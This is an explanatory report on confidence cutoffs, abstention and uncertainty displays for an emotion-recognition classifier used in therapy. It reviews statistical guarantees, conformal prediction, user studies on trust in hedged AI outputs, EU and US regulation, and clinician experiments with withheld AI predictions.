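Only a cutoff of 0.90 supports the promise of an error rate below 20 percent, and only 30 percent of readings pass it. A larger test set would help, but the error rate at 0.80 is so close to the limit that it would take more than 4,000 passing readings to establish that the true rate is below 20 percent, if 19 percent of those readings were wrong. The existing data would already support a cutoff of 0.80 if the limit were 23 percent, and clinics might prefer that tradeoff.

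The standard used in the table is slightly too lenient because the developers tried three cutoffs. Each has up to a 5 percent chance of passing by luck when its true error rate is above the limit, so the chance that at least one does so could be as high as 15 percent. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of cutoffs tried, so each of the three must meet a standard of 0.05/3, or 1.67 percent. The 0.90 cutoff just passes at 1.58 percent, and its corrected upper bound is just under 20 percent. With ten cutoffs, the standard would be 0.5 percent, and 0.90 would fail with an upper bound of about 21 percent.

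They can avoid this penalty by fixing the order of the tests in advance. They start with the strictest cutoff, test each one at the full 5 percent level, and stop at the first failure. Here 0.90 passes and 0.80 fails, so the developers use 0.90. The method works only if they stop there and don't try 0.85 because the result was disappointing.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm automates the search by repeatedly halving the range of possible cutoffs. It divides δ by the number of steps, which would be ten for 1,000 readings. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using about 5,000 images to choose the cutoff and another 5,000 to check it. With a 1 percent error limit and a δ of 0.001, the chosen cutoff accepted 78.6 percent of the new images, and the network misclassified 0.92 percent of those. Without a cutoff, the network classified about 93.5 percent of images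 correctly, so a strict limit was much easier to meet than it would be for emotions.

The guarantee assumes that the test readings resemble future ones and are independent, but segments from the same client are not independent. If the 300 passing readings carried only as much information as 150 independent ones, an observed error of 15 percent would no longer support the guarantee, even without the correction for several attempts. Developers with few clients should calculate the bound by client or recruit more clients, since recording more segments from the same people helps less.

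The guarantee also applies only to the average over all readings shown. A system can meet it even if half of its "afraid" readings are wrong, as long as those readings are rare, or if it does much worse for some groups of clients. Each emotion therefore still needs to be checked separately after the system meets the overall limit.

### Starting from the reviewers' time

A clinic can also start from the number of withheld readings its staff can handle. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the corresponding problem, the *bounded-abstention model*, in which one fixes a minimum coverage and then finds the classifier and selection rule with the lowest selective error.

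Suppose the therapist has 15 minutes after each session to rewatch withheld segments. At 20 seconds each, she can rewatch 45 of the 200 segments, or 22.5 percent. A cutoff of 0.60 withholds 20 percent, or about 40 segments, which she has time to rewatch. A cutoff of 0.70 withholds 35 percent, or 70 segments, which would take more than 23 minutes. Based on her time, 0.60 is the better choice, but 26.5 percent of the readings shown at that cutoff are wrong.

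Setting such a cutoff is easy because it needs no reference labels. The developers sort the scores from some typical sessions and place the cutoff so that the right share falls below it. Kintsugi's *dam*, a voice model that the company has released openly, works with a budget of this kind: users can configure what fraction of cases the model marks as indeterminate. The model's documentation leaves indeterminate cases out of sensitivity and specificity, so a larger budget can make both figures look better without any change to the model. Buyers need to see the budget next to the accuracy. (Kintsugi itself is closing its commercial operations, as its founder announced in Chang's *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*.)

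Setting the cutoff to fit a review budget does not guarantee an acceptable error rate. If the clinic also requires an error rate of at most 20 percent, no cutoff for the imagined classifier meets both requirements. The clinic would have to find more time for review, accept more errors, get a better classifier or do without the readings. Raising the cutoff to 0.90 would meet the error limit, but it would withhold readings for about 140 segments per session, and the therapist would have time to rewatch only 45 of them. Chow's rule treats the cost of withholding as constant, but it would be much higher for the 95 segments she never looked at than for the 45 she checked.

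## Showing or withholding low-confidence readings

With a cutoff of 0.70, "sad, 0.62" for segment 31 should not appear as an ordinary reading. The designers still have to decide whether the therapist sees a gap, a notice, a grey word or a number instead, because each could lead her to a different conclusion about the same twenty seconds.

### Seven displays for one segment

| Display | What appears at segment 31 | What it tells the user | Likely misreading |
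|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A gap in the timeline | Nothing, not even that the system analysed the segment | The client showed no emotion |
| Notice of abstention | "No reading: too uncertain" | The system tried and could not decide | The recording failed |
| Labelled reading | "Sad (low confidence)" | The best guess, and that it is weak | The client was slightly sad |
| Number | "Sad: 62%" | The confidence score | The client was 62 percent sad |
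| Verbal category | "Possibly sad" | The rough range in which the score falls | Whatever chance the reader associates with "possibly" |
| Likeliest emotions | "Sad or neutral" | The main alternatives | It must be one of these two |
| Referral | "Please review this segment" | What to do next | Something alarming happened |

The first two displays hide the guess, so it can't influence the therapist when she rewatches the segment, but she also loses a reading that may well be right. "Sad or neutral" gives her the most information about how the client came across, but she has to weigh the two emotions herself. A referral works only if someone is there to act on it. A client who sees "Please review this segment" at home may worry until the next session.

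### What people take the displays to mean

A gap is especially ambiguous on an emotion timeline because "neutral" is one of the five classes. The therapist can't tell whether the system classified the client as neutral, had too little confidence to assign a class, or never analysed the segment. A short notice removes this ambiguity and takes little space.

Readers may also take "Sad (low confidence)" to mean that the client is only slightly sad. The score measures how strongly the classifier favours "sad", not how sad the client is. A client who sobs with her face turned from the camera might get 0.40, while one who sighs like the actors in the training data might get 0.95. Pale colours probably make this mistake more likely, since charts often use a paler shade for a smaller amount. "The system is unsure whether this is sadness" is longer but harder to misunderstand.

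Showing confidence as a percentage is risky in therapy because clients may read it as the strength of an emotion. Cognitive behavioural therapists often ask clients to rate how strongly they feel an emotion from 0 to 100 percent, so "Sad: 62%" looks exactly like an entry in a client's own mood record. Experiments with clients would be needed to show how often they misread it this way.

People disagree about what confidence means even when it can't be mistaken for intensity. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about displays such as "85% confidence". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between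 meanings during their interview. Most still preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because percentages seemed more exact, so users' preferences are a poor guide to which display they understand.

Labels on weak readings can also make the unlabelled ones look confirmed. In Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment on hedged medical answers (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024), one participant wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." That assumption would be reasonable if nearly all unlabelled readings were right. For the imagined session classifier, 22.5 percent of readings above 0.70 are wrong, and the therapist should know that figure.

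### Prediction sets

"Sad or neutral" could be the two highest-scoring emotions. *Conformal prediction* is a more principled way to decide how many emotions to list. It produces a *prediction set*, which is short when the classifier's confidence is high and longer when it is low. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure, which works with any classifier, in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*.

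The developers first choose an error rate α, such as 0.10, and collect *n* labelled segments that they did not use for training. For each one they compute how badly the classifier did on the right answer:

$$s_i = 1 - p_{\text{right label}}$$

If the right label was "sad" and the classifier gave it 0.62, then *s* is 0.38. If the right label was "afraid" and the classifier gave it only 0.11, *s* is 0.89. The developers sort these values from lowest to highest and take the one at position

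$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 segments and α = 0.10, the position is 100 × 0.90 = 90. If the 90th value is 0.85, the prediction set for a new segment contains every emotion *k* for which $1 - p_k$ is at most 0.85, or equivalently, every emotion with a score of at least 0.15.

For segment 31, the scores were sad 0.62, neutral 0.19, afraid 0.11, angry 0.06 and happy 0.02. Only "sad" and "neutral" score at least 0.15, so the screen shows "sad or neutral". A lower target error rate makes the list longer and less informative. For an error rate of 5 percent, the developers would take the 95th value instead. If that value is 0.92, every emotion with a score of at least 0.08 is included, and the screen shows "sad, neutral or afraid".

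If the new segment is like the 99 others, its value of *s* is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, and in all those cases the set includes the right label. This holds even if the classifier's scores aren't calibrated, though poor scores make the sets longer.

### What the 90 percent does not promise

*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that a prediction set containing two diseases, B and D, at 95 percent confidence means "that the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". Hullman and colleagues warn against applying the guarantee to a specific set in this way. The 95 percent is how often the procedure produces a set that includes the true disease across many cases, not the chance that this patient's set includes it.

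The difference matters for clients who are unlike most others. Suppose 10 percent of segments come from clients who show little emotion, and the sets for those segments include the right label only 60 percent of the time. If the sets for everyone else include it 93.3 percent of the time, the average is still 90 percent, so the system meets its guarantee. No useful method can guarantee 90 percent for each individual without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Developers can aim for 90 percent within groups that they define in advance, such as clients with a particular accent, but this requires more labelled data.

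The finished system's average success rate also depends on the sample of segments used to calibrate it. With 99 calibration segments, the real rate typically differs from 90 percent by about three percentage points, and with 1,000, by about one. As with recalibrated scores, the difference can be much larger at a clinic whose recordings are unlike the calibration segments.

The set also doesn't show how its labels ranked. A therapist who sees "sad or neutral" may think the two are equally likely, even though the classifier scored "sad" more than three times as high as "neutral". The guarantee applies only to the reference label, which may not be what the client felt.

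A short set can mislead. In segment 32, "happy" scored 0.81, and if no other emotion reached 0.15, the set would contain only "happy". The client later said she had been terrified. A single emotion on the screen looks certain, even though the guarantee allows one set in ten to leave out the correct emotion.

### Whether prediction sets help people judge emotions

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested such sets on lay participants. In one of their three tasks, people assigned Reddit comments to one of ten emotions. Fifty people had no help, fifty saw the classifier's three most likely emotions, and fifty saw a conformal set, averaging 2.49 emotions. The researchers matched the two kinds of list on how often they contained the right answer, and told participants this rate.

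People shown conformal sets chose the right emotion 59.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.4 percent for those who always saw three emotions. Both groups did better than people without help. When the researchers used a less efficient version that averaged 2.77 emotions per set, accuracy fell to 56.9 percent, mainly because fewer sets contained just one emotion.

The experiment supports varying the length of the list instead of always showing two or three emotions, but it doesn't establish that a therapist would interpret "sad or neutral" well. Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single option, which is when the classifier was most confident. Participants also saw the right answer after each comment, which a therapist never does. The classifier's first choice was right 67.2 percent of the time, so participants would have done better by always accepting it, although the comparison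 is somewhat unfair to them because the classifier had learned from comments labelled in the same way.

### Less trust or better judgment

An uncertainty label can lower trust in every reading, or it can help people reject wrong readings while still accepting right ones. To distinguish these effects, researchers need to report acceptance rates for right and wrong readings separately. The gap between the two rates shows how well people tell right readings from wrong ones.

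Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, did this with 210 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read recorded conversations in which a person told an AI system, GPT-4.1, which puzzle piece to place. They then judged whether it had chosen the right one. Each participant saw one version of the system's messages:

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Gap |
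|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message with a description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, with hedges on real errors only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, with hedges set by the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

The third version put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and on none of the right ones. It worked very well, but the researchers had to know the right answers to place the hedges, so no real product could do this.

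In the fourth version, as in a product with a cutoff, the system hedged whenever the spread of its stated beliefs exceeded a fixed threshold. Compared with the description alone, these hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves by about 7 percentage points and acceptance of right moves by more than 18. The wording was the same as in the successful version, but on the moves used in this study, the model's uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right from wrong. A designer who works on the wording of a label but never checks how well the scores rank the readings could get the same result.

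The description helped even without a score, because people could compare the piece the system had chosen with the one they had asked for. A session classifier could similarly list the cues behind a "sad" label, such as a flat voice and long pauses. The therapist could then check those cues, although a feeling is much harder to verify than a puzzle piece. The participants also judged recordings and said what they would do, so their choices had no consequences.

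### Hedges in the first person

Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. Its answers were right half the time. In two groups, half of its answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

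| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but they were not significant. If we treat the estimates as ordinary averages, people accepted about 67 percent of wrong answers without hedges and 52 percent with first-person hedges. Both groups accepted nearly all the right answers, so the people who saw first-person hedges were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

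The more likely explanation is that the hedges made people check, since random hedges couldn't have shown them which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34.1 percent of hedged answers and 23.0 percent of unhedged ones. Their accuracy was about the same on both, at 75.7 and 73.6 percent, which suggests that the hedges made them more careful in general. People without AI searched the most and were right slightly more often than any group with it.

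A therapist can check a reading by rewatching the segment or asking the client, but she can't look up what the client felt. If she has no time to check, a hedge can only make her trust the system less. First-person wording fits a chatbot better than a timeline, because a client who reads "I'm not sure, but she seems sad" could get the impression that someone was watching her.

### Numbers, labels and marked words

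Warren and colleagues compared several formats for showing confidence in an experiment with 5,151 adults in the United States. Each person saw one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or medication. Some answers had a label ("high" or "low" confidence), a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent speech bubble or a sentence about whether sources agreed. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

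On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, still well above the midpoint. The effect was small, did not depend on whether the answer was right, and did not differ significantly between the formats. The study measured impressions from one screenshot, so it can't show what happens after a therapist has seen hundreds of labels. Still, the results make it doubtful that replacing a percentage with a word would change much on its own.

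Participants' trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after they learned whether an answer marked as high-confidence was right, and by 0.41 points for an answer marked as low-confidence. A wrong reading that passes the cutoff may therefore damage trust more than one the system flagged as low-confidence.

Marking uncertainty in more detail does not necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

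People who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI 73.0 percent of the time, compared with 67.4 percent without any marking. The diagram did not change agreement, but people checked less, opening links for 31.8 percent of questions compared with 55.7 percent in the group without marking. This may be because the diagram looked like a check the system had already done. With the single bar, people accepted fewer right answers (76.6 percent compared with 82.7) and more wrong ones (55.1 percent compared with 51.7). A label should do the opposite, although these differences could be due to chance. None of the displays improved accuracy, and the reason may again be the model's scores, which were often too high even for wrong answers.

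Word-level highlighting needs testing before therapy software uses it in written session summaries, because a therapist who sees one red word in a paragraph might conclude that the rest is reliable.

### Turning the confidence display on or off

*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) compared showing an AI's confidence with withholding it. Each of 135 participants classified 192 blurry images into 16 categories, first alone and then with advice from one of three classifiers. Half the participants saw only the classifier's first choice. The others saw all 16 categories in shades of green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

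The display raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14 percent with the best classifier, which was more accurate than people, and lowered them by 23 percent with the worst. It made no significant difference with the middle one. The display also made people with the worst classifier more likely to switch from their own answer, when they needed to switch less. That classifier had the largest calibration error, so its dark greens may have misled them. The researchers could not separate the effects of calibration and accuracy, because the two varied together. The display also combined confidence with a list of alternatives, so either could have caused the results.

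*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found no clear advantage for numbers. In a visual reasoning task, people who saw predicted probabilities recovered from 37.5 percent of wrong AI predictions, compared with 16.2 percent for those who saw explanations written by a language model. The overall difference among the displays narrowly missed statistical significance. AI help more than doubled accuracy, but nearly all the gain came from the prediction itself.

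### Asking users to answer first

Experiments suggest that having a therapist write down her own impression of segment 31 before she sees the AI's reading, "sad", is a weak safeguard, although it does ensure that she didn't copy that impression from the screen.

In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with AI advice. In 203 cases, a participant's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Participants dropped their right answer in 94 of those cases (46 percent) after seeing the advice. In a later step, each group received a different aid. The 18 people who saw confidence levels became significantly more accurate, but the AI was right on about 77 percent of questions, so following it more often would also have raised their accuracy.

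Doctors can have the same problem. In Srinivasan and Thomason's *Adjust for Trust* (2026), doctors diagnosed written cases, then saw a simulated AI diagnosis with a perfectly calibrated confidence score, and rated their trust in the system after each case. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its right diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise. They didn't judge each diagnosis on its merits, even though they had an accurate confidence score and had already made their own diagnosis.

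The researchers had more success when they adapted the display to the user's trust. When trust was high, the system gave reasons its answer might be wrong, and when trust was low, it gave reasons supporting the answer. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent across the doctors and a group of laypeople answering science questions. The method relied on participants reporting their trust after every case, which therapists are unlikely to do for every segment.

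Everyone in these experiments answered first, so we can't tell how much worse people would have done otherwise. Answering first for every segment would take too long in a 200-segment session, so it would be more practical to ask for the therapist's impression only where the system's reading could change her notes.

### Published design guidance

*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) advises that systems tell users when a prediction is uncertain or based on incomplete data. This general principle rules out leaving a gap without explanation, but it doesn't settle which of the other six displays to use.

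Apple's *Human Interface Guidelines* advise designers to find out what their confidence values mean before showing them, then express them as familiar concepts or suggested actions. They also advise against showing low-confidence results when confidence is known to correspond to quality. Google's *People + AI Guidebook* describes three main formats for showing confidence: categories (such as high, medium and low), a list of the best alternatives, and numbers. It cautions that numbers require users to understand probability.

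For segment 31, a suggested action could be "Unclear: sad or neutral. Rewatch before using in notes." This avoids the word "low", names the alternatives and gives the therapist a next step. It follows the guidance and fits the evidence that hedges help when they lead to checking, but nobody appears to have tested this wording with therapists. Users can also misread suggested actions. For example, a doctor could mistake Kintsugi Voice's "Further Evaluation Recommended" for a finding of mild depression.

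If designers use verbal categories, they should define each one by its observed accuracy. For example, "usually right" could cover calibrated scores from 0.70 to 0.90, with the range and the reference label one click away. Each category should mean the same accuracy for every emotion.

### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. This includes a session classifier that uses video and sound, but not one that uses only the transcript, because written words are not biometric data according to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices.

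Article 5 has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover clients of an ordinary private practice, but it could apply to a university counselling service or an app that an employer gives its staff. The Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly and does not accept that it covers detecting burnout or depression at work.

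Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required anyone who legally uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. A clinic must therefore tell the client that the classifier is running, but Article 50 does not require it to disclose the confidence scores, the cutoff or how many readings the system withheld.

The Act also classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings stricter duties. These were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. This later date will often apply to a tool that reports "signs of depression" to support a diagnosis.

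Once the duties apply, Article 13 will require instructions that state the system's accuracy and help users interpret its output. Article 14 will require the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. A well-tested label could help a maker meet both requirements. Neither article sets a minimum confidence or requires hiding weak readings.

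### The law in the United States

US federal law has no general rule on showing emotion readings. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software, but only if it serves health professionals and lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or patterns from a signal acquisition system.

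A tool that searches a transcript for signs of depression and shows the therapist the relevant passages might qualify for this FDA exemption. A tool that infers depression from the sound of a voice probably would not, and one that shows its result directly to the client could not. An emotion timeline that makes no medical claim may fall outside the FDA's authority, so the same reading of "sad, 0.62" could be regulated in one product and not in another.

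The FDA's guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies these conditions. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that labelling describe a model's inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations. Both documents leave the choice of cutoff to the maker, who must justify it with evidence if the product needs FDA review.

Illinois goes much further. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids licensed therapists to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". The wording is not limited to faces and voices, so it appears to cover transcripts as well as video. It also appears to cover readings such as "signs of depression" as well as "sad". The Act makes no exception for readings that are labelled uncertain or pass a confidence cutoff.

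Therapists in Illinois may still use AI for administrative work and some supplementary tasks, such as keeping records, as long as they remain responsible for the output. If they record or transcribe a session for a supplementary task, they must first tell the client in writing what the AI will do and get their consent. Each violation of the Act can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

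## Whether cutoffs and labels stop clinicians from over-trusting

The most direct test of abstention with clinicians comes from hospital medicine. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of these or none. The AI system therefore makes a separate prediction for each of the three conditions. It can withhold some and show the others, much as an emotion timeline can have gaps between its readings.

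### Withholding wrong predictions

Each clinician worked through nine online cases adapted from real patients. Each case included a history, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians rated how likely each of the three conditions was and chose treatments. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to determine the reference label.

Clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions and 134 to see a version that replaced some of them with the message "the model defers to you". Before continuing, the second group had to pick the correct meaning of the message from three options. The correct answer was that the system might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition, and that the clinician should judge alone.

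The AI got about 75 percent of its 135 predictions right. The researchers singled out 28 predictions that were nearly all wrong and compared the clinicians' decisions on them:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diagnosed a condition that was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed a condition that was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
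| Right treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Gave a treatment that was not needed | 38% | 53% | 40% |

Wrong predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 10 percentage points, and abstention recovered most of that loss by withholding them.

However, clinicians missed 46 percent of the conditions that were present, compared with 39 percent without AI, although this difference was not statistically significant. Missed treatments rose by 35 percent relative to the cases without AI, which was a statistically significant increase. Unneeded treatments stayed about the same, so they didn't offset this increase.

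For diagnoses, the clinicians seem to have become more reluctant to say "yes" after an abstention, but no worse at telling the sick from the healthy. They detected 54 percent of the conditions that were present instead of 61 percent, but this loss was nearly offset because they correctly ruled out 79 percent of absent conditions instead of 73 percent.

The extra missed diagnoses appear only in the comparison with the no-AI baseline, which the order of the cases weakens. Everyone did the three cases without AI first, so clinicians who grew tired or hurried could have missed more later for reasons unrelated to the message. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to the two AI groups, so comparing those groups avoids this problem. Withholding wrong predictions halved the false diagnoses, from 43 to 21 percent, and hardly changed the missed ones (44 and 46 percent).

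### No real cutoff was involved

Jabbour and colleagues picked the 28 predictions to withhold by hand, knowing which ones were wrong, rather than using a confidence score. Judging by their accuracy figures, they withheld about 25 of the AI's 35 or so wrong predictions and only about three of its 100 right ones.

A confidence cutoff can't come close to that. Of the readings that the imagined session classifier withholds at 0.70, 47 percent are right.

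The study's own numbers allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. On the predictions that the AI mostly got right, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 80 percent without AI and 85 percent with it. Withholding a right prediction therefore costs about 5 points of accuracy, and withholding a wrong one gains about 8 (from 56 to 64 percent). If *p* is the chance that a prediction is right, withholding it improves accuracy when

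$$8(1-p) > 5p, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{8}{13} \approx 0.62$$

If the gains and losses were the same, withholding the session classifier's readings below 0.70 would improve accuracy by about 2 points per withheld reading instead of 8. The inputs have wide margins of error (the 64 percent could be anything from 54 to 73), and the estimate counts a missed condition and a false alarm as equally bad. Still, the estimate suggests a real cutoff would help clinicians much less than the hand-picked one did.

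### Simulated clinicians

Many estimates of what abstention can do are made without observing how anyone reacts to it. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, used emergency department records from two US hospitals, Vanderbilt University Medical Center and Beth Israel Deaconess. One AI model predicted at triage which patients would die or need intensive care. Another predicted at discharge which patients would return within 30 days. An "auditor" model then suppressed predictions that seemed likely to be wrong or highly uncertain.

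The records supplied the decisions that real clinicians had made without the AI. To simulate what they would have done with it, the researchers applied two rules:

- If the patient was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, the clinician always accepted the prediction. For other patients the clinician accepted it 20 percent of the time.
- The clinician changed a decision only when the AI predicted a worse outcome than the clinician had expected.

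When the auditor suppressed a prediction, the simulated clinician kept the original decision. The table gives the AUC that medical papers usually report, which measures how well the risk ratings separate patients with the bad outcome from the rest. The last column covers three versions of the auditor.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | All predictions shown | Some suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
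| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773 to 0.784 |
| Triage, Beth Israel | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806 to 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905 to 0.914 |
| Discharge, Beth Israel | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885 to 0.917 |

Suppressing AI readings removed most of their benefit at triage, where the AI was better than the clinicians, and most or all of their harm at discharge, where it was worse. A cutoff can therefore do more harm than good when the classifier is more accurate than its users.

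The results depend on the rules the simulated clinicians follow. A clinician who always accepts warnings about elderly patients will over-trust a poor model, so suppressing its warnings is bound to appear to help. The researchers varied the 20 percent acceptance rate and got similar results, but they did not test removing one of the rules. The simulation also can't reproduce the problem that Jabbour and colleagues observed, because a simulated clinician who sees no prediction never becomes more reluctant to act.

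Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how users would interpret a missing prediction. They add that users might start to ignore predictions that appear only some of the time. Or users might learn that the system hides its weak predictions and then trust the visible ones too much, which would be dangerous if the model got worse and the auditor failed to notice.

### Why clinicians might miss more after an abstention

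Clinicians may read "the model defers to you" as a hint that the condition is absent. Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking clinicians what the message meant, but someone can answer correctly and still be swayed by the message in later cases. A clinician who treats the message as weak evidence against pneumonia will diagnose pneumonia less often, whether or not the patient has it. That fits the results, in which missed diagnoses rose and false ones fell.

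The predictions that remained on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. If the AI rates heart failure at 85 out of 100 and gives nothing for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily and the clinician may settle on it. Misreading the message would also lead to fewer pneumonia diagnoses, so the overall figures can't show which explanation is right. The paper doesn't report whether clinicians missed more when the AI had rated another condition as likely, which would help to tell. In an earlier experiment with wildlife photographs, people saw either the whole AI output or none of it, so no other prediction could draw attention away from what the system withheld.

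A third possibility is that the message made the cases seem harder. On a scale from 1 to 4, clinicians rated the difficulty at 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all predictions and 1.27 with some withheld. Jabbour and colleagues suggest this may have pushed people into slow, analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. This seems the least convincing of their explanations, because the difference is only a tenth of a point and confusion about a hard case should produce false diagnoses as well as missed ones.

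Each explanation would need a different design response. Clearer wording, such as "no reading: too uncertain", could correct a misread message, but it would do little for a therapist who skips segment 31 because segment 30 has a bright "angry" label.

### Pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty

Three other experiments kept the advice on the screen and varied what clinicians learned about its uncertainty. In the first, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* by Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 30 pharmacists checked whether the pills in a photographed bottle matched a reference picture. Each did 100 checks with AI help and 100 without.

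Half of them saw only whether the AI thought that the imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The others also saw a histogram of the AI's predicted probabilities, which it had calculated 50 times for each image. The real model was right more than 98 percent of the time, but the researchers selected images so that its advice was wrong in 18 of the 100 checks. The table gives the share of right decisions:

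| AI's advice | No AI | Advice only | Advice and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly said to reject | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrongly said to accept | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Rightly said to accept | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrongly said to reject | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists from bad advice to accept a wrong drug, based on the difference between 76.7 and 83.3 percent right decisions. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, and the percentages correspond to 23 and 25 right decisions out of 30, a difference of two.

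Based on the percentages, pharmacists who saw the histogram accepted about 18 of 360 wrong drugs, compared with about 34 for those who saw only the advice. The histogram group also rejected about 86 of 1,140 correctly filled bottles, compared with about 52. That is roughly two extra unnecessary rejections for each additional wrong drug caught, which most pharmacies would probably accept. However, the histogram group made slightly fewer correct decisions overall (93.1 percent compared with 94.2).

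The histogram helped mainly by getting pharmacists to heed more of the AI's correct warnings to reject a bottle, which accounted for almost all the additional catches. Pharmacists also followed its false warnings less often, in 13.8 percent of cases instead of 18.8 percent. They were faster too, so they don't seem to have become more accurate by checking for longer.

Each group had 15 pharmacists, so a few unusually careful people could explain much of this. The results also aren't broken down by how uncertain the histogram looked, so we can't tell whether pharmacists distrusted the advice more when the histogram showed more uncertainty.

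### Confidence scores in breast imaging

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, came closer to testing that. They had 28 clinicians, about 60 percent of them radiologists, classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians classified ten images without help, then ten with an AI diagnosis, then ten with a probability for each class as well. Two further sets also marked the suspected tumour. The AI was right 81 percent of the time. The researchers counted a top probability below 90 percent as low confidence.

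Compared with showing no score, showing a low confidence score reduced clinicians' agreement with the AI by 0.19 points and their trust in it by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. Clinicians also spent longer on those images. A designer would want these effects, but they are small. The study doesn't report whether agreement fell more for wrong diagnoses than for right ones, so clinicians may have trusted every low-confidence diagnosis less.

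The abstract also reports that high confidence substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance that reduced accuracy. The paper's results don't support the claim about trust, since the increase was 0.10 points and not significant (p = 0.169).

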